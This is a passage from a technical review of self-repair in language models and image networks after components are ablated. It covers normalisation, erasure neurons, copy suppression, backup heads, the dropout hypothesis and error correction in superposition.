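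Garg and Beck also tested whether the recovery relied on particular heads. They made all eight heads in one layer at a time attend equally to every earlier position instead of selecting among them. With 10 per cent zeros, accuracy averaged 95.3 per cent over the ten layers, about the same as without the ablation. If recovery had depended entirely on selective attention in any one layer, the average would have dropped by almost ten points. The heads still passed on an average of the earlier positions, so this is a milder test than deleting them.

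The five existing models ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion weights and came from the Gemma, OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. They answered multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, and factual questions about a short passage. Garg and Beck deleted words, replaced them with common words such as "the" and "of", scrambled the letters inside them, or inserted irrelevant sentences. Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Deleting and replacing words lowered it the most, followed by scrambling letters and then inserting irrelevant sentences. Accuracy fell most on the factual questions.

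A correct answer is weaker evidence of recovery here than in the number task, because Garg and Beck left the answer choices intact and protected the answer in the factual passages. A model may be able to pick "dry palms" from four choices using a few surviving words and what it already knows, without restoring the question.

Their clearest result about training noise comes from training the 10-layer model further on sequences in which zeros replaced half of the numbers, with the original numbers as the targets. Before this training, the model's accuracy fell to 50 per cent when 40 per cent of the numbers were damaged. Afterwards, it fell that far only when 90 per cent were damaged, and accuracy on intact sequences barely changed. When zeros replaced 90 per cent of the numbers in training, the model tolerated less damage than the one trained at 50 per cent, and its accuracy on intact sequences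 fell to 60 per cent.

Similar training also made the Llama model more robust, especially on factual questions, though the best amount of damage depended on the task. Training on damaged input can therefore teach a model to use the redundancy in its input better. As with data augmentation in image networks, this doesn't require the model to have spare heads.

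## Is the recovery an error correction or a side effect?

Much of the recovery that researchers measure in language models is a side effect of how the models normally work. Normalisation scales up whatever remains after an ablation, and components that suppress the answer suppress it less when it weakens. Neither effect restores the lost information. Some attention heads probably supply the answer from another source, which is closer to error correction, but in most experiments researchers can't distinguish this from a side effect.

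### Normalisation

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, because the head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest, so the model then divides by a smaller number, S′. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda derived the change in the right token's logit when no later component responds:

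change = (S/S′ − 1) × L + (S/S′) × ΔE.

Here L is the logit before the ablation, and ΔE is the change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Zeroing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Without normalisation, the logit would have fallen by 0.5. The self-repair is therefore 0.19, or 38 per cent of the head's direct effect, although no other component has changed its output. If the head had contributed only 0.1, the logit would have risen by about 0.1, which would make the head look harmful. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zeroed a head in the last layer of a small model, where only normalisation could respond.

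The final normalisation can't correct a wrong answer, because it multiplies every logit by the same factor. If an ablation leaves the right token with a logit of 9.5 and a wrong one with 9.7, a factor of 1.02 changes these to 9.69 and 9.89, so the wrong token still has the higher logit.

The amount of this repair also depends on the kind of ablation. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, on 99 per cent when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

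### Components that oppose the answer

McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers lower the top prediction less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced this effect to individual units, which they called erasure neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right token's logit and a later unit that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7, so together they add 0.3. If the head is ablated, the unit stops subtracting, and the logit falls by only 0.3. By the usual measure, the model has repaired 70 per cent of the head's direct effect, even though nothing has replaced the 0.3 that the pair contributed.

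A few units can account for a lot of this repair. In Llama-7B, the unit in the final MLP layer that repaired the most made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. This somewhat exaggerates the unit's importance, because its change is the largest among 11,008 units, and many of the smaller changes cancel out. The units that repair the most also differ between texts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no unit was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

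Copy suppression is a similar effect in attention heads. A copy-suppression head attends back to a word that the model is about to predict and lowers that word's logit. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small are copy-suppression heads.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the repair on the name task comes from weaker copy suppression. They zeroed heads that find the right name and copy it to the output, and split the fall in the answer margin into

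loss = D − R − B − N.

D is the direct contribution of the removed heads, R is the amount by which copy suppression weakened, B is the change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, produced a total repair of 0.97. Weaker copy suppression (R) supplied 0.32, the other heads and MLP layers (B) 0.51, and normalisation (N) 0.14. The copy-suppression heads had been lowering the margin by only 0.41, so if they had stopped completely, they would have supplied 0.41 instead of 0.32.

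The sources of repair differ greatly even within one family of models. Gupta and colleagues removed heads with a total contribution of about 0.8 from each of six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. The table shows the results.

| Weights | Removed (D) | Weaker suppression (R) | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation (N) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
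| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

(The two columns for other heads and MLP layers add up to B.)

Weaker suppression accounted for most of the recovery in the smallest model, and other heads accounted for nearly all of it in the next two. In the three largest models, the output still lost more than half of the removed contribution. The three smallest models ended up with a larger margin than before the damage. A mechanism that restored the missing value would only return the margin to its original level, so the overshoot of 0.23 in the 1-billion-weight model suggests that the response isn't matched to the amount lost.

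In that model, one head accounted for at least 90 per cent of the helpful changes in other heads. Freezing it at its normal output raised the loss by only 0.10, but freezing the copy-suppression heads as well raised it by another 0.94. Copy suppression apparently weakened when that first head couldn't respond. In the largest model, freezing 34 responding heads raised the loss by 0.30, although the heads' net response had been only 0.07. So some heads in large models respond helpfully, but changes in other heads may cancel most of the benefit.

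Gupta and colleagues also removed the ablated heads' output from only the input of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads still responded, but the backup heads, which had responded to the full ablation, hardly did. The copy-suppression heads therefore seem to react directly to the missing signal, and the backup heads seem to react to changes elsewhere in the model.

Copy suppression probably has a purpose other than repair. In the four smaller Pythia models, the margin rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls. Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression develops to correct this excess, which would make the repair a by-product. But the excess disappears if the right name is compared with the average of all other tokens, so this explanation is tentative.

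### Compensation as a fixed response

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They claim that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated component always oppose it with a fixed strength, and that ablation merely removes this opposition.

In one experiment, four models with 7 to 9 billion weights (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, a core of one or two MLP units provided 53 to 57 per cent of the support for the right verdict.

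They describe any change to a core unit as a dose. Let a be the unit's output on a statement, a′ its output on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the unit to a value v gives the dose

λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′).

Suppose the unit outputs 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, so the midpoint m is 4. The normal output of 6 is a dose of 1. At the midpoint the dose is 0, and the unit no longer distinguishes true from false. At 2, the dose is −1. Setting the unit to zero gives a dose of −2, which removes the signal for "true" and pushes the unit further towards "false" than the false statement does. For a pair with outputs of 5 and 4, the same ablation gives a dose of −9. Zeroing the unit therefore applies different doses to different statements, which may help explain why self-repair is so noisy.

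To measure how a later component responds, Ahmad and colleagues nested one intervention inside another. They first set the core to the chosen dose, and gave the partner statement the mirror-image dose. Within this altered model, they then replaced the later component's output with its output on the partner, and recorded how much support for the right verdict fell. This fall, E, is the component's contribution at that dose, including its effects through other components. It is negative if the component opposes the right verdict. They claim that it follows

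E(λ) = own + γλ.

The constant "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. They call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. For one unit in Mistral, own and γ are both about −0.4. This unit lowers support for the right verdict by 0.8 in the intact model, by 0.4 when the core's signal is missing, and by almost nothing when the signal is reversed. It therefore reduces the damage by opposing the right verdict less, but doesn't support that verdict anywhere in this range.

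Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, of which 54 were single MLP units and most of the rest were parts of attention heads. They found 52 counterweights and 16 relays, all with γ reliably different from zero. Of the other 13 components, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays may be very different elsewhere in the models, because the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

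They fitted the lines to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance at these doses, depending on the model. But interpolating between the two nearest measurements gave about a quarter of the lines' squared error, and a quadratic curve about a sixth. The responses are therefore smooth and roughly linear, but the test gives no reason to prefer a straight line to other smooth curves. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off.

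The weights provide some evidence that the response is fixed. Components tend to respond more strongly when their input weights better match the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the match can't be used to tell whether a component is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicts the component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the response.

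Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name task in GPT-2 small, with two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could affect followed the law, all with a negative γ. The strongest response was −0.89, in a negative name mover, and the next strongest was −0.13. A second negative name mover's response was curved, but it became straight when the researchers also controlled the first one. These results depend heavily on the measurement in the intact model. Without it, two of the later heads no longer passed the test, and one earlier head passed even though the intervention couldn't affect it.

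### Two estimates of normalisation's share

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation might account for around 30 per cent of the repair, while Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5 per cent. The two figures measure different things, so they hardly conflict.

Rushing and Nanda measured the repair from normalisation as a share of the ablated head's direct effect, then averaged that share over the tokens where each head contributed most. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100 per cent, which can change the average a lot. For example, shares of −40 and 60 per cent average 30 per cent with this limit and 10 per cent without it. Elsewhere they describe their reported figure of 30 per cent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the total repair is 0.3, then 30 per cent of the direct effect is 0.15, which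 is half of the repair. They treat the figure as only a rough indication.

Ahmad and colleagues instead asked how much normalisation could have changed the contribution of one later component. A 2 per cent enlargement adds 0.2 to a logit of 10, but it changes a component's contribution of −0.8 only to −0.816. This change is tiny and makes the component oppose the answer more, so it can't explain why a counterweight opposes it less. However, their intervention shortens the stream less than a deletion would, because it replaces the core's signal with an opposite one, and they say their bound doesn't apply to deletions.

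Gupta and colleagues' figure for GPT-2 XL is a more direct estimate of normalisation's share of the total repair. It is 0.14 out of 0.97, or about 14 per cent, for one task and one set of ten removed heads.

### Counterweights or dormant backups?

A negative γ doesn't show that a component has merely stopped opposing the answer. In the first section's toy example, one unit supplies a value of 10 and a backup supplies whatever is missing. As the first unit's output falls from 10 to 5 to 0, the backup's rises from 0 to 5 to 10, and the total stays at 10. The backup's output follows a straight line with own = 10 and γ = −10, so it would count as a counterweight under the dose law, even though it restores the lost value exactly.

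The constant "own" is more informative. If it is positive, the component still supports the right answer when the core carries no signal, so its support must come from another source. The strongest counterweight in each of the four models has a negative own, so without the core's signal it still opposes the right answer, only less strongly. Own is positive for about a third of the 52 counterweights, but it is usually very small. One unit in Mistral, with an own of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093, behaves as a backup would, contributing almost nothing in the intact model and about 0.095 when the core's signal is missing.

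The backup name movers in GPT-2 small also do more than reduce their opposition to the right name. Five of the seven heads that followed the law on the name task are on Wang and colleagues' list of backups, and Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup is the release of a response already present in the intact model. But as a group, the backups already added directly to the right name's score in the intact model, and Wang and colleagues found that they added much more once the name movers were removed.

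Rushing and Nanda offer a possible reason, the iterative inference hypothesis. Many heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The earliest one does it and leaves a signal in the residual stream that the job is done, so later heads do less. If the earliest head is missing, a later one does the job instead. In support, they found that backup name movers copied names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Adding some heads' output to their own input also made those heads contribute less. But Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads aren't repaired.

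If the hypothesis is right, this kind of recovery restores the computation but is still a side effect. A second head computes the answer, but the model may have learned this arrangement because it builds up predictions gradually, rather than because it protects against damage.

Ahmad and colleagues say their account would be refuted by a component that hardly responds to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. The best place to look for one is close to the normal dose, where the core's signal is only slightly weaker or stronger than usual. A counterweight should oppose the answer slightly less when the signal is weaker and slightly more when it is stronger. A backup with a threshold would not respond to either small change, and would become active only when the signal fell far enough. The toy backup would respond to any weakening but not to strengthening, because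 its output can't fall below zero.

Ahmad and colleagues tested no dose above 1 and only one dose, ½, between the intact core and a missing signal, so they could have missed a threshold close to the normal dose. Apart from the ten heads in GPT-2 small, their evidence comes from a single true-or-false task with a one-token verdict, so it is too early to say that one law explains self-repair in general.

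### Survival without repair

A network can also survive damage without any later component compensating. Veit, Wilber and Belongie, who deleted layers from image networks in 2016, described a residual network as an ensemble of many paths, most of them much shorter than the full depth. Suppose a network has two layers, f and g, each of which adds its output to its input x. If both are linear, the network's output is

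x + f(x) + g(x) + g(f(x)),

which is a sum of four paths. Deleting f leaves x + g(x), so two of the paths survive unchanged. With n layers there are 2ⁿ paths, the average path passes through only half of the layers, and deleting one layer leaves half of the paths intact. Real layers aren't linear, so the sum is only a picture of what happens. But it shows how a network can lose a layer and keep working because the remaining paths still do what they did before.

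It is also unclear how much of the damage from an ablation comes from losing what a component computed, because any change of the same size to the residual stream might do similar harm. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They replaced a block's output with its average and measured the loss of accuracy on 50,000 photographs. They then applied a change of exactly the same size at the same place, but shuffled across the channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed.

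In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by nearly as much. The 90 per cent interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer without Mamba blocks, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did, so the method can detect the loss of useful content. For single blocks in MambaVision, however, the drop in accuracy gives little information about what each block computes.

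Removing blocks together gave a different result. With all six attention blocks removed, the smallest model lost 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the six separate losses. With shuffled changes to the same blocks, it lost only 7.8 points, or 2.5 times the corresponding sum, even when Kousar and Zia shuffled neighbouring blocks in the same way so that their changes still reinforced one another. For pairs of blocks, though, shuffled changes reproduced most of the extra loss, and real removal caused a significantly greater loss for only one of the four pairs with the largest extra losses. A joint loss greater than the sum of the separate losses is therefore weak evidence of backup unless the experimenter also controls for the size and direction of the changes. Gong and colleagues included a control of this kind for GPT-2 small by removing other sets of heads that did similar damage.

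Kousar and Zia interpret the large group losses as a sign that the blocks compensate for one another. But accuracy can also fall this way without compensation. Suppose the right answer's score leads by 5, and each of six blocks contributes 1 to that lead. Removing any one block leaves the answer right, while removing all six makes it wrong, even though no block responds to the loss of another. Shuffled changes would do less harm because they don't all lower the right answer's score. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to record how the remaining blocks' contributions change after each removal, as they do in language models.

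## Is the recovery caused by noise in training?

A language model trained without dropout can still recover from an ablation, so dropout isn't necessary for the recovery. Dropout might still make the recovery stronger. Testing this would require comparing recovery in models that differ only in their dropout rate, and nobody seems to have done that.

### The dropout hypothesis

When Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, they suggested that dropout had caused them by training the model to keep working when some of its parts fail. They called this a hypothesis and wrote that finding the origin of the backups would need more work. The hypothesis requires that GPT-2 was trained with dropout, and *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that it was, at a rate of 0.1.

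However, this dropout is a poor match for the damage that the backups repair, which is the loss of a whole head. In GPT-2, dropout zeroes individual values in the output of each attention layer. That output has 768 values per token in GPT-2 small, and dropout zeroes about 77 of them on average in each pass, so every head loses about a tenth of its output. The chance of losing a whole head is practically zero.

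Many transformers also drop individual attention weights during training, which comes closer to removing a head. Wang and colleagues found that the name movers give the right name 59 per cent of their attention on average. If dropout zeroes that weight in a tenth of passes, a name mover can't copy the name in those passes. But all three name movers fail together in only one pass in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). By the earlier calculation for layers without spare units, a fourth head that copies names is then worth having only if everything else it could do is less than a thousandth as useful as copying names. Dropping attention weights therefore does little to favour learning eight backups.

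In theory, dropout favours equal shares, so it should produce eleven heads that contribute about equally, not the observed three main heads and eight backups.

### A model trained without dropout

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from McGrath and colleagues. Their 7-billion-parameter model recovered from damage even though it was trained without dropout, stochastic depth or any other random removal of layers.

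McGrath and colleagues conclude that this disproves Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. It does disprove the general claim that models repair themselves only because of dropout, but it doesn't show what produced the backups in GPT-2 small, where dropout may have contributed. Part of the recovery came from weaker opposition by MLP layers, which doesn't require redundancy. The response of later attention layers, which is more relevant, was most important after ablations in the earlier layers. By layer 22, most of the response came from the MLP layers.

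Llama-7B is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Rushing and Nanda observed self-repair in it, and Liu and colleagues note that the LLaMA developers don't report using dropout.

An informal test posted on a forum also suggests that compensation can occur without dropout. The author gave GPT-Neo, a model trained without dropout, ten random tokens followed by the same ten, and found four heads in one layer that attended like induction heads. Removing one of them raised the loss, while removing the other three lowered it, so those three seemed harmful. But once the first head was gone, removing the other three raised the loss, so they apparently helped only in its absence. It seemed to the author that models without dropout compensate less than models with it.

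This test is weak evidence because it covers only four heads in one model on artificial text, and the post gives no matching measurement for a model with dropout. Even a clear difference between GPT-Neo and GPT-2 could come from their training data or other differences between them.

All of these models were trained with some noise, because SGD noise is present in every run. McGrath and colleagues found the recovery puzzling because it protects the model against damage that never occurs in normal use, and so seems to waste weights. They suggest that gradient descent may occasionally break a component during training, which would favor models that can work without it, as dropout does. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture. If they are right, checkpoints saved a few steps apart should show components losing their function and later regaining it.

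The dropout-free result therefore shows that recovery doesn't require dropout, but not that a model would recover without any training noise. To test that, one would train a model with exact gradients over all its data and check whether it still recovers. This is feasible for a small transformer but would take a great deal of compute for a large one.

### Models that differ only in dropout

Liu and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They pretrained BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. They changed only the dropout rate between runs, using 0, 0.1 and 0.3, plus 0.15 for the larger Pythia. They wanted to know whether dropout still helps when a model sees each text only once and so has little chance to memorise it.

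The models without dropout did better on every task. They predicted text more accurately, and the Pythia models were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After further training, BERT without dropout answered questions about a passage more accurately and was slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout for only the first 35 per cent of training also made the models worse. In the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

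We would expect these drawbacks if dropout made the models devote some of their capacity to redundancy. But dropout also slowed learning and made it less stable, which could explain them without any redundancy.

Liu and colleagues then tested how easily they could change facts in the BERT models. They collected several phrasings of each fact, swapped the answers between facts of the same kind, and edited the models to give the new answers. They checked each edit with phrasings they hadn't used to make it.

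One editing method, MEND, uses the gradient for a new fact to change the weights of MLP layers, and is designed to leave other facts unchanged. Given enough training, MEND succeeded more often in the model without dropout, a statistically significant difference. The other method, ReFT, leaves the weights unchanged and learns to adjust the model's internal state at the first and last tokens of the text. It worked equally well with and without dropout.

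### Does harder editing mean more copies?

Liu and colleagues hypothesise that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, which makes the fact harder to edit. This is plausible, but a fact could also be harder to edit for other reasons, such as being spread across many units. If an edit reaches only half of the places that support the old answer, it could leave one of two complete copies intact, or five of ten units that each make a small contribution. The edit may fail in either case, but only the model with complete copies could lose half of those places and still have the whole fact.

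Separate copies of a fact might also serve different phrasings. A model could use one path to complete "The capital of France is" and another for "France is governed from". Editing the first path wouldn't change the second, so the edit would often fail on a new phrasing. But if one path were ablated, the other wouldn't necessarily replace it. Liu and colleagues recognise that independent representations of a fact could also make a model's answers less consistent.

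The equal success of ReFT is inconclusive, because ReFT adjusts the internal state after earlier layers have contributed to it and so may be able to override one copy or several. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that ReFT works in separate directions of the internal state, where the distance between stored facts matters less. The models without dropout had also learned more from the same text, which may by itself have made their facts easier to edit.

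Liu and colleagues didn't ablate components or measure self-repair. They also avoided methods that try to locate facts inside a network, because recent evidence suggests that what those methods find depends heavily on the input. Their experiment therefore provides only indirect evidence about how dropout affects storage, and it didn't test whether dropout makes a model better at recovering.

Researchers could run the missing test on the released pretrained models by removing the same kinds of heads from Pythia models trained with and without dropout and comparing the recovery. Since the models without dropout predict text better, a fair comparison would use an earlier checkpoint of the dropout-free model, with the same loss as the dropout model. It would also have to measure the contributions of backup heads, weaker suppression and normalisation separately, because dropout could increase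 one and reduce another.

Another comparison could vary what the noise removes. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) introduced a method that drops whole attention heads at random during training, so the model has to predict with a different set of heads each time. If models become robust to the particular kind of damage applied during training, this method should produce more backup heads than ordinary dropout at the same rate.

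### Improving on a guess

The iterative inference hypothesis explains recovery without relying on noise in training. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda describe each layer's input as a guess at the answer, and say that the layer reduces the remaining error. Suppose the right score is 10, and each of four layers closes half of the remaining gap. The score then rises from 0 to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375. Without the first layer, the other three still bring it to 8.75. The first layer had contributed 5, but removing it lowers the final score by only 0.625, so the later layers make up for 87.5 per cent of its contribution.

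In this example, removing any one layer causes a net drop of 0.625. The third layer contributes 1.25, so the model repairs half of the damage from removing it. The last layer contributes 0.625, so the model repairs none. The hypothesis therefore predicts more repair when the removed layer is followed by more layers that can do the same work.

It also predicts that later layers will reduce values that are too large. If the first layer adds 12 instead of 5, the later layers should bring the score down to 11, then 10.5, then 10.25. A backup that only fills a shortfall would leave the score at 12.

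Rushing and Nanda report that models build up their predictions gradually and can still be fairly accurate without the final layer. The backup name movers also copy names in some ordinary text when no component is missing, so they aren't only backups. But some heads, including those in GPT-2 small that steer attention away from the repeated name, belong to long chains of computation that later layers don't seem to repeat.

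The example also assumes that every layer can compute the answer on its own. Iterative inference can explain why a later head takes over when an earlier one fails, but not why the model has several heads that can perform the same task.

### Layers that reverse each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers respond to both shortfalls and excesses in the outputs of neighbouring layers. They compared the directions of what different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means perpendicular and −1 means exactly opposite. Layers further apart did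 not oppose each other on average.

Training produces this pattern. It was absent from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model after 5 per cent of its training, appeared by 21 per cent and then grew stronger. To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, the researchers multiplied one layer's output by factors between 0 and 2. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the factor. When the factor was 0, the next layer's output pointed partly in the same direction as the missing output, as if to replace it. This replacement was strongest in the network's earlier layers. The researchers warn that it may come from a separate mechanism.

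Patrawala and colleagues examined the strongest directions in a layer's output and found that the next layer completely reversed some and added about half as much again to others. As with erasure neurons, ablating a layer changes nothing in a direction that the next layer completely reverses. But where the first layer adds 1 and the next adds another 0.5, the same ablation removes 1.5. One ablation can therefore look fully repaired in one direction and worse than expected in another. They suggest that layers add several possible interpretations of a token and that the next layers remove the unsuitable ones, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

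GPT-2 and Phi, the two families without the pattern, both have designs that include dropout after the attention and MLP layers. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively suggest that this design explains the difference. If so, dropout would reduce this kind of correction, which would fit Srivastava and colleagues' argument that dropout discourages units from correcting one another's mistakes.

The variance calculation suggests why. Suppose one layer writes 1 to a coordinate of the residual stream, and the next writes −1 to cancel it. With dropout at 0.1 on the second layer's output, the −1 is dropped in a tenth of passes, leaving the coordinate at 1. In the other nine tenths, rescaling makes the correction slightly too large, leaving −0.11. There would be no error if neither layer had written to the coordinate.

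However, GPT-2 and Phi also differ from the other families in other aspects of their training, so two families are too few to isolate the effect of dropout. Knowing that a model's design includes dropout also doesn't tell us what rate its developers used. And dropout can't eliminate every kind of opposition, since GPT-2 small has negative name movers.

### Spare capacity and cues that agree

Spare capacity could explain why a model has several heads that can do the same job. A head with nothing more useful to learn can duplicate an existing function without making the model worse. If so, redundancy should increase with model size when the training data stay the same, and decrease when there is more to learn from the data.

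Doimo and colleagues' image networks broadly fit this prediction, but Gupta and colleagues' Pythia models don't, because the three largest repaired much less of the damage than the three smaller ones. A larger model may use its extra capacity to learn other things. Spare capacity also explains only why there is room for copies, not why training produces them.

One possible reason is that different cues in language often point to the same answer. Wang and colleagues remark that SGD is unlikely to select perfectly redundant components, but that components are more likely to look redundant in a narrow part of the training data. For example, two heads may do different jobs across all the training text but still give the same answer in every sentence of one experiment.

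In the name task, for example, the heads that steer attention away from "John" pass on two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. In an ordinary sentence, both signals point to the same word. When Wang and colleagues made them conflict, both affected where the name movers attended, and position had the larger effect. A model could learn both because each is useful in other text, even without any training pressure to withstand damage.

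If this explanation is right, recovery should weaken when the cues disagree. Ablations on sentences from fixed templates can't test this, because the cues agree in those sentences. A better test would remove the same heads on sentences where the cues disagree and check whether the backup heads still produce the right name.

### Interference between features

A network may also need error correction because its features interfere with one another. When features overlap, as they do in superposition, reading one also picks up a little of the others. For example, if three other features are active and each overlaps with the one being read by 0.1, the error can reach 0.3. Later layers can enlarge such errors even if every unit works perfectly.

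*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how a network can compute with features that share units. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and only a few are present at a time. To detect when two features are both present, a network could use a separate unit for every pair, but 1,000 features would need 499,500 units. In the paper's construction, each unit instead responds when at least two features from a random subset are present. Averaging the units whose subsets contain both features gives a good estimate for that pair, because the interference from other features differs between units.

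Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights contains the information about all the pairs, which means many units can share this work before training begins.

The errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues added error-correction layers that bring each value back towards 0 or 1. We can see the principle in a single value x. The formula

max(0, 2x − 0.5) − max(0, 2x − 1.5)

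turns every value up to 0.25 into 0 and every value from 0.75 upwards into 1. An absent feature that reads 0.1 returns to 0, and a present one that reads 0.9 returns to 1. With correction layers, a network with d units per layer can imitate a computation with about d^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 units, that is about a million features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes another construction that removes the error at each layer and so works at any depth.

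This is error correction in the strict sense, and training noise doesn't cause it. It could also protect a network against some damage. If 100 units each supply a hundredth of a feature, losing one lowers the feature's value from 1 to 0.99, and the next correction layer restores it to 1. But if an ablation removes the whole feature, the correction layer would leave its value at 0, because that is also the correct value for an absent feature. Interference can therefore explain recovery from small errors, but not how backup heads replace a name that has disappeared.

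Hänni and colleagues designed these networks by hand, and the evidence that training finds similar solutions is more recent and less complete. A simple form of correction needs only ReLU, the common activation function that turns negative values into zero. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) explains that ReLU removes negative interference if the true features are never negative. Subtracting a learned constant before applying ReLU can also remove small positive errors, but it reduces the true values too. For example, subtracting 0.15 removes an error of 0.1 but reduces a true value of 1 to 0.85.

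Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found a similar compromise in a network with 50 hidden units that computes 100 features, each active 2 per cent of the time. They trained it to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors especially heavily. The network encoded each feature across several units, with overlapping codewords, but its outputs were only about 81 per cent of the correct size. Shrinking the outputs reduces interference with the 98 or so features that are inactive on a typical input, whereas an error-correcting decoder would restore each active feature to its full value.

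The result depends on how researchers penalise errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a dispute over the same task. Another group argued that a network trained with the usual squared error mostly exploits the way the task mixes its features, without truly computing in superposition.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), the same two researchers looked for error correction in large language models. They pushed a model's internal state in a chosen direction and measured how much its later state or output changed. Roughly, they split each push into parts along different features, raised the size of each part to a power p, and estimated which p best predicted the change.

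Suppose one push has length 1 along a single feature, and another has the same length but is spread equally over 100 perpendicular features, with 0.1 along each. When p is 2, both pushes give a total of 1. When p is 4, the first still gives 1 but the second gives only 0.01. A value above 2 therefore means that the model responds strongly to a change in one feature and suppresses small changes spread over many, as it must to remove interference. The estimates stayed above 2 when the researchers changed the model, the layer and the method of measurement.

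This is promising evidence that language models treat interference differently from real features, and correction layers like those of Hänni and colleagues would produce such a pattern. But we can't tell from a high value of p which units do the correcting, whether the right values reappear, or whether dropout strengthens the effect. Testing the effect of dropout would again require matched models trained at different dropout rates.
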